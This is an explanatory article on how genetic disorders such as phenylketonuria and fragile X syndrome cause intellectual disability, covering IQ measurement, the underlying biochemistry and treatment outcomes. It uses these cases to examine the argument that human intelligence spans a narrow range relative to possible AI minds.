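# Severe cognitive impairment from single-gene and chromosomal changes, and what it shows about small differences between minds

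## The argument from similar brains and the terms it uses

Intellectual disability is markedly low intellectual and adaptive functioning that begins in childhood. Adaptive functioning means the skills of daily life, such as talking with other people, dressing or handling money. *Clinical Characteristics of Intellectual Disabilities* (US National Academies, 2015) lists causes as different as lead poisoning, iodine deficiency, alcohol exposure before birth and brain infection in childhood, and many cases have no known cause. Genes also play a major part. Humans have about 20,000 genes, and a defect in just one can be the reason a person needs lifelong care while their brothers and sisters have ordinary ability. Phenylketonuria and fragile X syndrome are both single-gene conditions. Down syndrome, the most common genetic cause in the United States, results from a larger change, an extra chromosome.

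The large effects of these small genetic changes are relevant to a debate about artificial intelligence. Some people who write about AI argue that human brains are all nearly alike, so human intelligence spans only a small part of the possible range, and a machine that reaches the bottom of the human range will soon pass the top. This is the narrow-range argument, and the genetic disorders at first seem to be strong evidence for it.

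### How the argument runs

The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), an essay by an American writer on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky describes two diagrams. The first is a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other, which is how intelligence looks in everyday life. In the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee and the two men all stand near the left end of a line that runs on far to the right, and the two men almost touch. His reasons for preferring the second diagram come to something like this:

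1. The everyday scale covers only human minds, because people deal socially only with other people. Anyone thinking about AI needs a scale that covers all possible minds.
2. The two men's brains have the same parts: a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus, a cerebellum.
3. What separates the two men is perhaps some "minor genetic differences", which Yudkowsky likens to "engine tweaks".
4. The distance in brain design between the less able man and a chimpanzee is far greater than the distance between him and Einstein.
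5. Therefore the human range is tiny in the space of brain designs.

The essay does not go on to argue that a narrow range of human intelligence implies fast AI progress. The clearest statement of that further step comes from a critic, Katja Grace (2015), who set it out in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* in order to reject it. According to the argument, imperceptible changes lead from the least intelligent human to the most intelligent, so AI development will cross the human range "in a blink", without spending years at the level of an employable but limited worker. *The range of human intelligence*, a page from AI Impacts, the research project for which Grace wrote, states the same step in terms of engineering effort. If human brains are nearly identical, crossing the human range should take little effort compared with reaching it from far below.

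The shared brain parts in premise 2 cannot show that the human range is narrow compared with the gap below it. When the essay appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias, one reader replied that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by the same reasoning the distance from mouse to Einstein is tiny too. Premise 4 therefore has to rest on some other measure of distance.

Another reader, Anna Salamon, asked which measure that was. One could rank minds by design effort, meaning the work and knowledge needed to build each one, or by what each can accomplish. On the first scale, she thought, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is obviously much larger than any gap among humans, because the genetic differences behind it took so much longer to evolve. On the second it is less obvious, since Einstein could solve problems that most people cannot even start. Yudkowsky granted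 the distinction but doubted that the two scales would differ as much as his readers supposed. He also objected to measuring minds by their accomplishments, because these depend on circumstances. If one clone of Einstein were free to do physics and another were shut in an asylum, the first would look far more intelligent. A third quantity is the physical difference between one brain and another. Step 5 is mostly about physical difference, while the prediction about AI is about design effort, so the argument needs some reason to think that physical difference indicates design effort.

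An advocate of the narrow-range argument could use genetic disorders to support premise 3. Nobody can list the genetic differences between Einstein and an unremarkable contemporary, so calling them "engine tweaks" is a guess. But for a single-gene disorder, geneticists can name the gene, and often the exact change in it, and the effect on ability is large and undisputed. The advocate could then argue that if one altered gene moves a person across much of the human range, the whole range must be due to tweaks.

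That would extend Yudkowsky's argument, because his own comparison does not involve a disorder. In the discussion on Overcoming Bias, the man at the lower end of his diagram works as a janitor, and Yudkowsky imagines that in a much less able society the same man would have been the brainy child who reads books during recess. Grace's wording, "the slowest humans", is broader and includes people with severe impairments. A reader who moves from one version to the other can easily miss that the lower end of the comparison has changed.

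Critics dispute the inference itself. Grace replied that the most intelligent people may be better instances of a common design without having a better design. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) compared Yudkowsky's argument with data Grace had gathered.

### Genes, copies and dosage

The phrase "minor genetic differences" in premise 3 covers several kinds of change, which cause damage in different ways. A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a product, usually a protein. Proteins are long, folded molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. Some are enzymes, each of which speeds up a particular chemical reaction; others form channels in the cell's surface or control when other genes are active. DNA is written in four chemical letters, and changing one letter may have no effect, alter the protein slightly, or cut the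 instructions short so that no usable protein results. A change that stops a gene from making a working product is called a loss-of-function variant.

Genes lie along chromosomes, the large packages into which a cell divides its DNA. Most people have 46 chromosomes in 23 pairs, one of each pair from each parent, so they have two copies of nearly every gene. In a recessive condition, one working copy makes enough of the gene's product, and only a person with two defective copies is affected. The parents of an affected child are usually healthy carriers with one defective copy each. Each of their children has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both defective copies, so one child can have a serious disorder while the others do not.

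In a dominant condition, one altered copy of a gene is enough to cause harm. Sometimes the altered protein interferes with the normal one. In other cases, called haploinsufficiency, the remaining normal copy cannot make enough protein on its own.

The sex chromosomes are an exception to the rule of two copies. Females have two X chromosomes, while males have one X and a much smaller Y that lacks most of the X's genes. A boy who inherits a defective gene on the X has no spare copy, whereas a girl who inherits the same gene usually has a working copy on her other X and tends to be less affected or unaffected. Such conditions are called X-linked. In a US survey covering 1997 to 2008, 0.78 percent of boys and 0.63 percent of girls had intellectual disability, and the National Academies attribute part of the difference to X-linked causes.

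Gene dosage is the number of working copies of a gene. The normal number is two, and having too few or too many can do harm because the number of copies affects how much of the gene's product a cell makes. A cell with three copies, for example, tends to make about 50% more than normal. A copy number variant is a deletion or duplication of a stretch of DNA, and it often changes the dosage of several genes. An extra chromosome increases the dosage of hundreds.

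Some of these changes run in families, but many do not. A de novo mutation is a genetic change that is present in a child but in neither parent, and it typically arises in the egg or the sperm. Every child has some of these mutations, most of which have no noticeable effect. They explain why severe dominant disorders keep appearing in families with no history of them, even though people with these disorders seldom have children and so rarely pass the variants on.

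### What an IQ score measures

Geneticists can count letters and copies exactly. The other half of the comparison, the difference in intelligence, is much harder to put a number on. The usual number is IQ, which comes from a set of tasks in vocabulary, reasoning, memory and the like. An examiner adds up the points to get a raw score and compares it with the scores of a large sample of people of the same age. If the sample has mean μ and standard deviation σ (the unit of spread in a distribution), a raw score r lies

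z = (r − μ) / σ

standard deviations from the mean. Test makers then rescale the result so that the average is 100 and, on most tests, one standard deviation is 15 points. The Wechsler scales work this way, although *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients* (2025), a review of one disorder, notes that some other scales use 16. About 68 percent of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score below 70.

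An IQ score shows where a person stands relative to others. On a modern scale, a score of 50 is about 3.3 standard deviations below the mean, and about 4 people in 10,000 would score lower if scores followed the normal curve exactly. It does not mean half the intelligence of someone who scores 100. That misreading is natural because early testers divided a child's "mental age" by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical five-year-old scored 50.

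James Flynn, who studied the long rise in test scores, wrote in *Measuring Two Different Things* (Cato Unbound, 2007) that IQ numbers only place people in a "pecking order". In *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, Haier (2014) contrasted IQ scores with inches and grams, which have a true zero, so that one length or weight can be said to be twice another. According to *A Misuse of IQ Scores* (2018), IQ scores are at best ordinal, meaning that they rank people, but ten points at one place on the scale need not represent the same difference in ability as ten points at another.

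This complicates the use of the disorders in the narrow-range argument. Suppose an affected boy scores 50 and his sister 100. They are very far apart in rank among humans, but the scores don't measure how far apart they are on a line that also includes mice, chimpanzees and machines. AI Impacts concedes that no general measure is meaningful across the space of possible minds. But Flynn thought that a relative scale can sometimes be translated into rough absolute judgments if its links to real competencies are strong enough. For people with low scores, that means asking what they can do, such as whether they can follow speech or travel alone.

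It is also the better question because the tests become imprecise at the low end. Most do not go below an IQ of 40, and people who fail nearly every item receive the same lowest score even if their abilities differ, which psychologists call a floor effect. In *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms*, Sansone, Schneider and colleagues (2014) measured how common this is on the Stanford-Binet, a standard test with ten subtests. Their 311 participants had fragile X syndrome or autism and an IQ below 70. Among those with IQs in the 40s, 82.6 percent of all subtest scores were at the floor, compared with 37.1 percent for IQs in the 50s and 20 percent for IQs in the 60s. These shares are probably somewhat higher than they would be for people with intellectual disability in general, because the study admitted only people with at least one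 score at the floor.

In one example, ten-year-olds in the comparison sample averaged 24.31 points on a reasoning subtest, with a standard deviation of 3.37. A ten-year-old who gets 10 points is 4.25 standard deviations below that average, but the official tables stop at 3, so they overstate the child's performance. Two other participants, a nine-year-old boy with autism and a 19-year-old man with fragile X syndrome, both had an IQ of 40 and the lowest possible score on every subtest, but on a scale of everyday skills the boy scored 61 and the man 32.

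Sansone and colleagues proposed using the raw scores to calculate the true distance from the average, as in the example. The recalculated scores predicted everyday skills and vocabulary better than the official ones did, but explained only a further 3 percent of the variation in everyday skills. The method is also limited because it measures distance from a sample that contains hardly anyone at that level. For this edition of the test, about ten members of each age group were children in special education. *Cognitive and behavioral clinical outcome assessments in children* (2026), a paper on severe childhood epilepsies, still describes most cognitive tests as unsuitable for people with moderate or more severe disability, for the same reason. An average IQ of 40 or 45 for a genetic disorder therefore calls for caution, as it may partly reflect the lowest score the test can give.

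### The grades of intellectual disability

Diagnosis has also moved away from relying on IQ scores alone. The American Psychiatric Association (2024) requires significant limits in both intellectual and adaptive functioning, with onset during development, typically before age 18. An IQ of around 70 to 75 counts as evidence of limited intellectual functioning, but the Association no longer requires a particular score, and it asks clinicians to interpret the score in light of the person's actual difficulties. Its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, keeps four grades of severity but bases them on conceptual, social and practical skills instead of IQ bands.

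The World Health Organization's definition in ICD-11 follows the statistics more closely. Its member states approved this international classification in 2019, and WHO has used it for health reporting since January 2022. CISMeF's *Disorders of intellectual development* reproduces the general definition from a hospital catalogue in Rouen. The definition sets the threshold at about two standard deviations below the mean in both intellectual functioning and adaptive behaviour. Separate entries give the range for each grade: CISMeF's *Disorder of intellectual development, mild*, Find-A-Code's *6A00.1 Disorder of intellectual development, moderate* and CISMeF's *Disorder of intellectual development, severe*. The table converts those ranges into IQ points and adds the National Academies' descriptions of daily life.

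| Grade | Standard deviations below the mean | Percentile | Approximate IQ | Daily life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 to 3 | 0.1 to 2.3 | 55 to 70 | Learns practical skills and manages ordinary life with minimal support |
| Moderate | 3 to 4 | 0.003 to 0.1 | 40 to 55 | Looks after himself or herself with moderate support; travels to familiar places |
| Severe | 4 or more | below 0.003 | below 40 | Often understands speech but communicates little; learns simple routines; needs supervision |
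| Profound | 4 or more | below 0.003 | below 40 | Cannot live independently; needs close supervision and help with self-care |

The last two rows have the same numbers because, according to the CISMeF text, existing tests cannot reliably tell people apart below the 0.003rd percentile, or about 3 people in 100,000. Clinicians separate severe from profound disability by adaptive behaviour alone.

Most people with intellectual disability are far from that level. The American Psychiatric Association estimates that about 1 percent of people have an intellectual disability and that about 85 percent of cases are mild, which leaves one or two people in a thousand with a moderate, severe or profound disability. Poverty raises the risk of intellectual disability, and the National Academies report that the link is considerably stronger for mild disability than for more severe forms. People with severe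 or profound disability more often have other medical conditions, and those with profound disability often have a syndrome that was present at birth.

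## Phenylketonuria: a missing liver enzyme

In phenylketonuria, or PKU, the liver cannot properly process phenylalanine, an amino acid that cells use to build proteins. People get phenylalanine from food, and the liver normally converts what the body does not need into another amino acid, tyrosine. People with PKU have defects in both copies of a single gene, PAH, which impair this conversion. Most people with classical PKU develop severe intellectual disability if untreated, but most who follow a special diet from the first weeks of life have an IQ in the ordinary range. PKU is therefore a useful first case for the narrow-range argument, because the same genetic change can lead to very different outcomes.

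### From the gene to the blood

The PAH gene carries the instructions for phenylalanine hydroxylase, a liver enzyme that turns phenylalanine into tyrosine with the help of a molecule called tetrahydrobiopterin (BH4). In *Rethinking phenylalanine levels in phenylketonuria for optimal neurocognitive development beyond childhood*, Câmara, Florindo and colleagues (2025) report that the gene has more than 900 known variants. Of the 14 adolescents they studied in Lisbon, 11 had inherited a different variant from each parent. The variants leave the enzyme with 5 to 65 percent of its normal activity, which is one reason PKU varies in severity.

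When the enzyme fails, phenylalanine accumulates in the blood, while tyrosine is normal or low. A healthy adult has about 40 to 60 micromoles of phenylalanine per litre of blood (µmol/L), and a person with untreated classical PKU has more than 1,200. Before birth the mother's body removes the excess, so a baby with PKU usually seems healthy at first, and the level rises once the baby starts to drink milk.

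### Competition at the blood-brain barrier

The harm is almost entirely to the brain, and the most likely reason is how amino acids get there. The walls of the brain's blood vessels form a tight seal, the blood-brain barrier, which most molecules can cross only with a transporter. One transporter protein, LAT1, carries phenylalanine, tyrosine, tryptophan and several other amino acids, called the large neutral amino acids. Van Ginkel, van Vliet and colleagues (2017) report in *Presumptive brain influx of large neutral amino acids* that LAT1 is normally more than 95 percent saturated, so a rise in one amino acid leaves less room for the rest. Phenylalanine binds to LAT1 more tightly than any of the others.

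Biochemists describe this competition with a standard formula:

v = Vmax[S] / (Km(1 + Σ [Sj]/Kmj) + [S])

Here v is the rate at which an amino acid S enters the brain, and [S] is its concentration in the blood. Vmax is the transporter's maximum rate for S. Km is the concentration at which S would reach half that rate without competitors, so a low Km means tight binding. The sum adds up each competitor's concentration [Sj] divided by its Kmj. Competitors therefore have the same effect as weaker binding of S.

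*A mathematical approach for assessing the transport of large neutral amino acids* (Dahl and Berg, 2015) lists the constants and ordinary blood levels needed to work an example for tyrosine. The constants below come from experiments on rats in 1987, and the blood levels are averages from healthy volunteers.

| Competitor of tyrosine | Blood level (µmol/L) | Km (µmol/L) | Level divided by Km |
|---|---|---|---|
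| Leucine | 113.2 | 29 | 3.90 |
| Phenylalanine | 36.4 | 11 | 3.31 |
| Tryptophan | 25.0 | 15 | 1.67 |
| Valine | 223.8 | 210 | 1.07 |
| Isoleucine | 59.4 | 56 | 1.06 |
| Histidine | 74.0 | 100 | 0.74 |
| Methionine | 14.0 | 40 | 0.35 |
| Sum | | | 12.10 |

Tyrosine itself has a blood level of 41.1, a Km of 64 and a Vmax of 96.6 nanomoles per minute per gram of brain. At a normal phenylalanine level, its rate of entry is

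v = 96.6 × 41.1 / (64 × (1 + 12.10) + 41.1) ≈ 4.5 nanomoles per minute per gram.

Now let phenylalanine rise to 1,200 µmol/L and leave everything else alone. Its entry in the last column goes from 3.31 to 109.1, the sum becomes 117.9, and

v = 96.6 × 41.1 / (64 × (1 + 117.9) + 41.1) ≈ 0.52 nanomoles per minute per gram.

Tyrosine entry falls by almost 90 percent, although the blood contains as much tyrosine as before. With a set of constants from 1975, in which phenylalanine binds less tightly, the same calculation gives a 73 percent fall in the tyrosine that the transporter carries.

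de Groot, Hoeksma and colleagues (2013), in *Phenylketonuria*, measured the effect in people. They injected radioactive tyrosine into 16 patients aged 16 to 47, most of them on treatment since birth, and followed it into the brain with a PET scanner. In the patient with the lowest phenylalanine, 233 µmol/L, each gram of brain cleared 0.055 millilitres of blood plasma of tyrosine per minute. In the patient with the highest, 1,362 µmol/L, the figure was 0.021. The formula with the 1987 constants predicts about 0.047 and 0.011 for these two people, if their other amino acids were at ordinary levels. It therefore gets the direction and the rough size right but makes the fall too steep. Across all 16 patients, the phenylalanine level explained 57 percent of the variation in tyrosine entry.

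### What goes wrong inside the brain

The brain may lack tyrosine mainly because the liver no longer makes it, rather than because competition slows its entry. *In vivo catecholaminergic metabolism in the medial prefrontal cortex of ENU2 mice* reports that *ENU2* mice, which have a defective version of the same gene, had 34 µmol/L of tyrosine in their blood, compared with 83 in normal mice. The level in their brains was lower by nearly the same proportion.

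van Vliet, Bruinenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Large Neutral Amino Acid Supplementation Exerts Its Effect through Three Synergistic Mechanisms*, found much the same for tyrosine in these mice, with 55 percent of the normal level in the blood and 52 percent in the brain. Leucine is a better test of competition, because the liver defect does not affect its supply. Its level in the blood did not differ significantly from normal, yet the brain had only 77 percent of the usual amount. Valine and isoleucine followed the same pattern. Methionine did not fall, however, and histidine rose to 139 percent of normal, which simple competition for entry does not predict. Part of the explanation may be that LAT1 also carries amino acids out of the brain. If phenylalanine slows their exit as well as their entry, a large drop in entry need not leave the brain with an equally large shortage.

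In tyrosinaemia type 1, another enzyme in the same pathway fails, and the standard drug treatment raises tyrosine instead of phenylalanine. Van Ginkel and colleagues calculated that phenylalanine entered the brains of nine treated children at well under half the normal rate, and such children often have cognitive difficulties. But the rates came from the formula, not from measurements, and the children's blood was also low in phenylalanine, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

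The altered chemistry could impair the brain in at least three ways. One is by slowing the production of protein, which a growing brain needs. In the PET study, patients whose brains took in less tyrosine also built less of it into protein, and tyrosine entry explained 57 percent of the variation. This correlation comes from 16 people, with no healthy comparison group, and the researchers caution that tyrosine incorporation is not identical to total protein synthesis.

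Another is a lack of neurotransmitters, the chemicals nerve cells use to signal to one another. The brain makes dopamine and norepinephrine from tyrosine, and serotonin from tryptophan. In the mice studied by van Vliet and colleagues, serotonin was at 35 percent of normal and norepinephrine at 57 percent. When the researchers added other large neutral amino acids to the food for six weeks, serotonin rose to 71 percent and norepinephrine to 86 percent. Serotonin stayed below normal even though brain tryptophan recovered fully, and brain phenylalanine remained six times too high. These results fit a second hypothesis, that phenylalanine directly inhibits the enzymes that make these neurotransmitters.

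The third is damage to myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds signals along nerve fibres. Câmara and colleagues describe how phenylalanine inhibits an enzyme needed to make cholesterol, a main ingredient of myelin. They also describe white-matter abnormalities in patients' brain scans that partly disappear under good dietary control. Nobody has established how much each process contributes to the disability. There is strong evidence that high phenylalanine in the blood causes the harm and slows the entry of other amino acids into the brain, but much weaker evidence about which later effect matters most.

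### IQ with and without treatment

Most people with classical PKU who grew up without treatment had an IQ below 50, in the range of moderate to profound disability. Floor effects in IQ tests and a bias in who was diagnosed both affect this figure. Before routine testing, doctors mostly found PKU by examining people who already had a disability, so they missed those who had developed well. Bik-Multanowski, Bobis-Wozowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Proteasomal activity and disease outcome in phenylketonuria patients*, point to such people, who had little or no impairment despite long exposure to high phenylalanine.

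In the 1960s, health services in Europe and the United States began testing newborns for PKU with a few drops of dried blood. Babies who test positive now start treatment within about ten days of birth. The diet excludes most natural protein, including meat, fish, eggs and ordinary cereals, and replaces it with a formula that contains the other amino acids but no phenylalanine.

Screening created a natural experiment. Children born just before and just after its introduction inherited the same kinds of PAH variants, but only the later ones received the diet in time. The two groups could even include siblings. One man in the PET study was diagnosed at age three, after screening had detected PKU in his sister. The comparison is imperfect because screening also finds mild cases that doctors would once have overlooked, but the difference in outcome is far too large for those cases to explain.

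According to *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*, each four weeks without treatment at the start of life lowers IQ by about 4 points. If the loss continued at that rate for a year, it would total roughly 50 points, about the difference between an average score and the scores common among untreated people.

The same review covers 28 studies of people whose treatment began early, each with 4 to 103 patients. Average IQ ranged from 94 to 104 in 11 studies of children and from 90 to 108 in nine studies of adults. Most averages were a little below 100, but a healthy group that takes an old test usually averages more than 100, because test scores have risen over the generations. Comparison groups are therefore a better baseline than 100. In the studies that had them, children with PKU scored 5 to 13 points lower on the Wechsler tests, and adults scored 2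 to 16 points lower. The smallest gap in each age group was with unaffected brothers and sisters, who share much of the patients' family background. In one of the larger comparisons, *Social-cognitive functioning and social skills in patients with early treated phenylketonuria* compared 95 Dutch patients with 95 controls of similar age, education and family income. The patients averaged 101 and the controls 108.

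Several of the review's authors work for PTC Therapeutics, which sells a drug for PKU, and the review concludes that patients need better treatments. Its figures nevertheless show that the diet reduces a deficit that would often have exceeded 50 points to perhaps 5 or 10.

### How much harm each increase does

Among treated people, the remaining deficit depends on how well they keep phenylalanine down. *The complete European guidelines on phenylketonuria* cites Waisbren and colleagues' meta-analysis of 40 publications. Each additional 100 µmol/L in childhood phenylalanine levels was associated with an IQ 1.3 to 3.1 points lower. For average levels over a lifetime, the difference was 1.9 to 4.1 points.

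These slopes apply to treated patients with average levels between about 400 and 750 µmol/L, and they do not extend well to untreated PKU. At the lifetime rate, a rise from 400 to 1,200 µmol/L would lower IQ by only 15 to 33 points, which is less than untreated children lost. Timing probably explains much of the difference, since the diet protected treated patients in their first months. The studies are also observational. Families who manage the diet well may differ from others in ways that affect a child's IQ, and a child with learning difficulties may find the diet harder to follow.

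Average phenylalanine levels also don't show how much the level fluctuates. *Adult cognitive outcomes in phenylketonuria* traced the medical records of 56 early-treated English and Italian adults back to childhood and found that fluctuations predicted their cognitive scores at least as well as the average did. Fluctuation in childhood and the average level in adulthood together accounted for around 40 percent of the variation in scores.

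Much of the rest has nothing to do with the PAH variant. Bik-Multanowski and colleagues tested 81 treated Polish children and adolescents, many of whom had the same variant in both copies of the gene. Among those who did, IQ ranged from 2.6 standard deviations below the population average to 2.0 above it. Some of the spread may come from the transporter. Patients with a common variant of a LAT1 gene scored about half a standard deviation higher than those without it. The difference was only just statistically significant. The carriers also had slightly lower phenylalanine, but too little to explain the gap in scores at the rates above.

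### Remaining deficits and the debate on safe levels

People treated early tend to have trouble with attention, working memory, planning and speed of thought rather than with intelligence in general. Some of these problems appear to be reversible. In *The effect of improved dietary control on cognitive and psychiatric functioning*, Burgess, Kelso and colleagues (2021) put nine adults back on the diet an average of 19 years after they had given it up. Over 12 months, their average score on an index of working memory and processing speed rose from 91.9 to 99.4, and their anxiety and depression eased. The study was small, one participant dropped out, and there was no comparison group, so practice on the tests could explain part of the gain.

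At the start of the study, the participants' phenylalanine averaged 1,108 µmol/L, close to an untreated level, yet their estimated IQ averaged 97. This shows that a brain that has developed under treatment can withstand for years a level of phenylalanine that would severely damage an infant's brain. The study cannot show how common such outcomes are, because it excluded people with intellectual disability.

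The dispute over how strict treatment should be centres on this difference between infancy and later life. Doctors once allowed children to stop the diet at about six. European and American guidelines now recommend lifelong treatment, with phenylalanine below 360 µmol/L until age 12. After that, the European limit rises to 600 while the American one stays at 360.

Câmara and colleagues examined the range between the two limits in their 14 adolescents. Those whose average exceeded 360 before age 12 had lower IQs, while those whose average exceeded it afterwards did worse on a test of attention. This fits the idea that early exposure affects general intelligence and later exposure affects concentration. But only four participants were in the high-exposure group before age 12, and the two with IQs below 70 had the same severe variant in both copies of the gene. The authors also did not correct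 for the many comparisons they ran. They call for larger studies to determine whether levels between 360 and 600 are safe.

Adults often exceed either limit. In *Health-related quality of life in a european sample of adults*, 71 of the 108 early-treated adults with a current measurement were above 600 µmol/L, and the median IQ of the 37 with a test result was 97. The diet is unpleasant and takes up a good deal of social life, so a stricter target is a real burden. A 2026 paper, *Treatment goals for adults with early treated PKU*, proposes that patients and their medical teams weigh the evidence and set adult goals together.

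### Unaffected carriers and affected children of mothers with PKU

PKU is recessive, so the parents of an affected child are usually carriers, with one working copy of the gene. Their livers have roughly half the normal enzyme capacity, which is enough to keep phenylalanine at or near the ordinary level. They need no special diet, and their intelligence is unaffected. Losing both working copies can lower IQ by 50 points or more.

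High phenylalanine in a pregnant woman with PKU can harm a fetus that does not have the disease. Phenylalanine crosses the placenta, and the fetus cannot clear the mother's excess. Most children exposed to very high levels throughout pregnancy have intellectual disability and an unusually small head, and some also have heart defects. Nearly all of these children are only carriers, with one defective copy of the gene from the mother and a working copy from the father, a combination that leaves other carriers unharmed. A father with PKU also passes on one defective copy, but his children develop normally because they are not exposed to his phenylalanine in the womb.

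Pregnant women with PKU therefore need particularly strict treatment, and European guidelines lower their limit for blood phenylalanine from 600 to 360 µmol/L. If they bring their levels under control before conception and keep them there, their children usually develop normally. Comparing the children of mothers with PKU to the children of fathers with PKU separates the gene from its chemical effect, because the children's own PAH genes can be the same in both families while the amount of phenylalanine reaching the developing brain differs.

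### Drugs and gene editing

Newer treatments also work by lowering phenylalanine in the blood. Sapropterin, in use since 2008, is a synthetic form of BH4, the enzyme's helper molecule. It stabilises a defective enzyme and makes it more active, so it helps only patients whose enzyme retains some function. The body converts sepiapterin, sold by PTC Therapeutics, into BH4. The European Union and the United States both approved the drug in 2025. Pegvaliase is an injected enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine without help from the patient's own enzyme. Regulators first approved it for adults and older adolescents.

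Supplements of the other large neutral amino acids are meant to compete with phenylalanine at the blood-brain barrier. *Phenylalanine-Free Protein Substitutes for Next-Generation PKU Diets* describes the early clinical trials as small and inconsistent in dose and composition. According to the review, these amino acids also compete with one another, so extra leucine might keep out tyrosine as well as phenylalanine.

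Gene editing could remove the need for continual treatment. Researchers have used base editing, which changes a single DNA letter, to repair PAH variants in the livers of living mice, and the animals' phenylalanine levels fell to normal. The method is still experimental, and because PAH has many variants, an editor designed for one may not work on another. But the edit would not have to reach the brain, and repairing only a fraction of the liver's cells could be enough.

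The defect in PKU lies in the liver, and it harms the brain by altering the blood that supplies it. In a person who has had good treatment since birth, every brain cell still carries two defective copies of PAH, yet the brain has developed almost normally. An untreated person's low IQ is therefore not an example of what Yudkowsky called an "engine tweak". The genetic change is tiny, but by adulthood an untreated brain has grown for years in the wrong chemical conditions, and the resulting physical difference may be large.

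## Fragile X syndrome: one silenced gene

Fragile X syndrome is a better candidate than PKU for the "engine tweak" of the narrow-range argument, because the nerve cells themselves lack a protein they need. It is the most common single-gene cause of intellectual disability. Rajan-Babu and Chong (2016), in *Molecular Correlates and Recent Advancements in the Diagnosis and Screening*, put its frequency at about 1 in 4,000 males and 1 in 5,000 to 8,000 females. Males with the typical form have moderate to severe intellectual disability, often with anxiety, hyperactivity and strong reactions to sensory stimulation.

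### A repeat that switches off its gene

The gene is FMR1, on the X chromosome. The letters CGG repeat near its start, before the instructions for the protein. Most people have between 5 and 44 of these repeats. People with 55 to 200 have a premutation, and people with more than 200 have the full mutation, which causes fragile X syndrome.

A premutation can grow into a full mutation when a mother passes it on. Long runs of CGG tend to fold into hairpins, which can make the cell's copying machinery slip and add repeats. According to Rajan-Babu and Chong, mothers' premutations of 55 to 59 repeats became full mutations in 3.7 percent of cases, those of 80 to 89 repeats in 57.8 percent, and those of 100 or more in nearly all. Between 1 in 148 and 1 in 209 women carry a premutation. They do not have fragile X syndrome, although some premutation carriers develop a disorder of movement and memory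 late in life.

When the repeat exceeds about 200 copies, cells in the early embryo usually attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the repeat and to the gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. The DNA there also packs more tightly. The cell then makes little or no messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene used to build proteins. As a result, it makes little or no FMRP, the gene's protein, even though the instructions for FMRP are still intact. In fewer than 1 percent of cases, the cause is a deletion or a changed letter instead.

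A full mutation can add as few as 500 letters to the usual run of about 30 repeats, in a genome of some three billion letters. But it removes a protein that controls the production of many other proteins.

### What FMRP does at the synapse

FMRP binds to messenger RNAs. Nerve cells send many of these along their branches to synapses, the junctions between cells, so that synapses can make new proteins on the spot as they strengthen or weaken during learning. FMRP helps transport and stabilise the messenger RNAs, and Pretto, Yrigollen and colleagues (2014), in *Clinical and molecular implications of mosaicism in FMR1 full mutations*, describe it as a repressor of protein synthesis at synapses.

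The best-known account of how losing FMRP disrupts learning is the metabotropic glutamate receptor theory, which Mark Bear, Kimberly Huber and Stephen Warren put forward in 2004. Glutamate is the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter, and its metabotropic receptors start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. One of these receptors, mGluR5, prompts the synapse to make proteins that weaken the connection between neurons. This weakening is called long-term depression. FMRP normally limits the production of these proteins. Without it, according to the theory, each signal through mGluR5 has too large an effect and connections weaken too readily. A drug that dampened mGluR5 should therefore relieve many of the symptoms, even though it would not replace FMRP.

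Most of the evidence for the theory comes from knockout mice, in which researchers have disabled the mouse version of FMR1. Huber and colleagues found in 2002 that long-term depression was unusually strong in the hippocampus of these mice. In 2007 Gül Dölen, Bear and colleagues bred knockout mice with only half the usual amount of mGluR5. These mice had normal protein synthesis in the hippocampus and fewer seizures than other knockout mice. Their nerve cells also lacked the surplus of spines, the tiny outgrowths where synapses form. In later studies, drugs that block mGluR5 corrected several abnormalities even in adult mice.

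Other findings fit the theory less well. Halving mGluR5 did not correct the mice's enlarged testicles, which men with the syndrome also have. Besides restraining protein synthesis, FMRP acts directly on ion channels and plays a part in the cell's response to damaged DNA, according to Kim, Hessl and colleagues (2019) in *Association between IQ and FMR1 protein (FMRP)*. In people, brain scans at the US National Institute of Mental Health have not shown the expected excess of protein synthesis, although sedation may have affected the measurements. Drugs based on the theory also failed in clinical trials.

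### How IQ changes with the amount of FMRP

Kim and colleagues studied how much FMRP a person needs for ordinary intelligence. They grew cells from small skin samples taken from 184 people who had come to a fragile X centre in California for research between 2007 and 2018. They then added two antibodies that bind to FMRP, each carrying a different fluorescent dye. When both antibodies attach to the same FMRP molecule, the dyes are close enough for energy to pass from one to the other, and the resulting light indicates how much FMRP is present. The researchers divided this amount by the total protein in the sample and expressed the result as a share of the average among people with a normal number of repeats.

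Only 22 participants had a normal number of repeats, and only nine had a full mutation without shorter repeats. Another 130 had a premutation, which often lowers FMRP somewhat, and they made up much of the middle of the range.

The researchers fitted one straight line to people with less than about 70 percent of the normal average and another to people with more. If F is a person's FMRP as a fraction of that average, the lines are

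IQ = 54.48 + 88.97F (below the threshold)

IQ = 111.24 − 2.78F (above it)

which give these values:

| FMRP, as a percentage of the normal average | Average IQ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 108 |
| 70 | 109 |
| 50 | 99 |
| 34 | 85 |
| 17 | 70 |
| 0 | 54 |

IQ rises steeply with FMRP at low levels, then levels off. On the steep part of the curve, FMRP explains 48 percent of the variation in IQ, and each loss of 10 percentage points of FMRP goes with a loss of about 9 IQ points. On the level part, FMRP explains only 0.2 percent of the variation, and the slight downward tilt is well within chance. The lines for the two parts cross at about 62 percent FMRP, not 70, so the position of the bend is approximate. But people seem able to lose around a third of their FMRP without a measurable effect, much as carriers of PKU manage with half the usual enzyme capacity. About a third of the normal amount of FMRP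 is enough for an average IQ of 85.

The protein's function matters as well as its amount. Kim and colleagues excluded a ten-year-old boy from their calculations. He had an IQ of 40, although his 21 repeats were well within the normal range. He also had a point mutation, a change at a single place in the DNA, in the part of the gene that codes for FMRP. His cells made a normal amount of the protein, but it evidently did not work properly.

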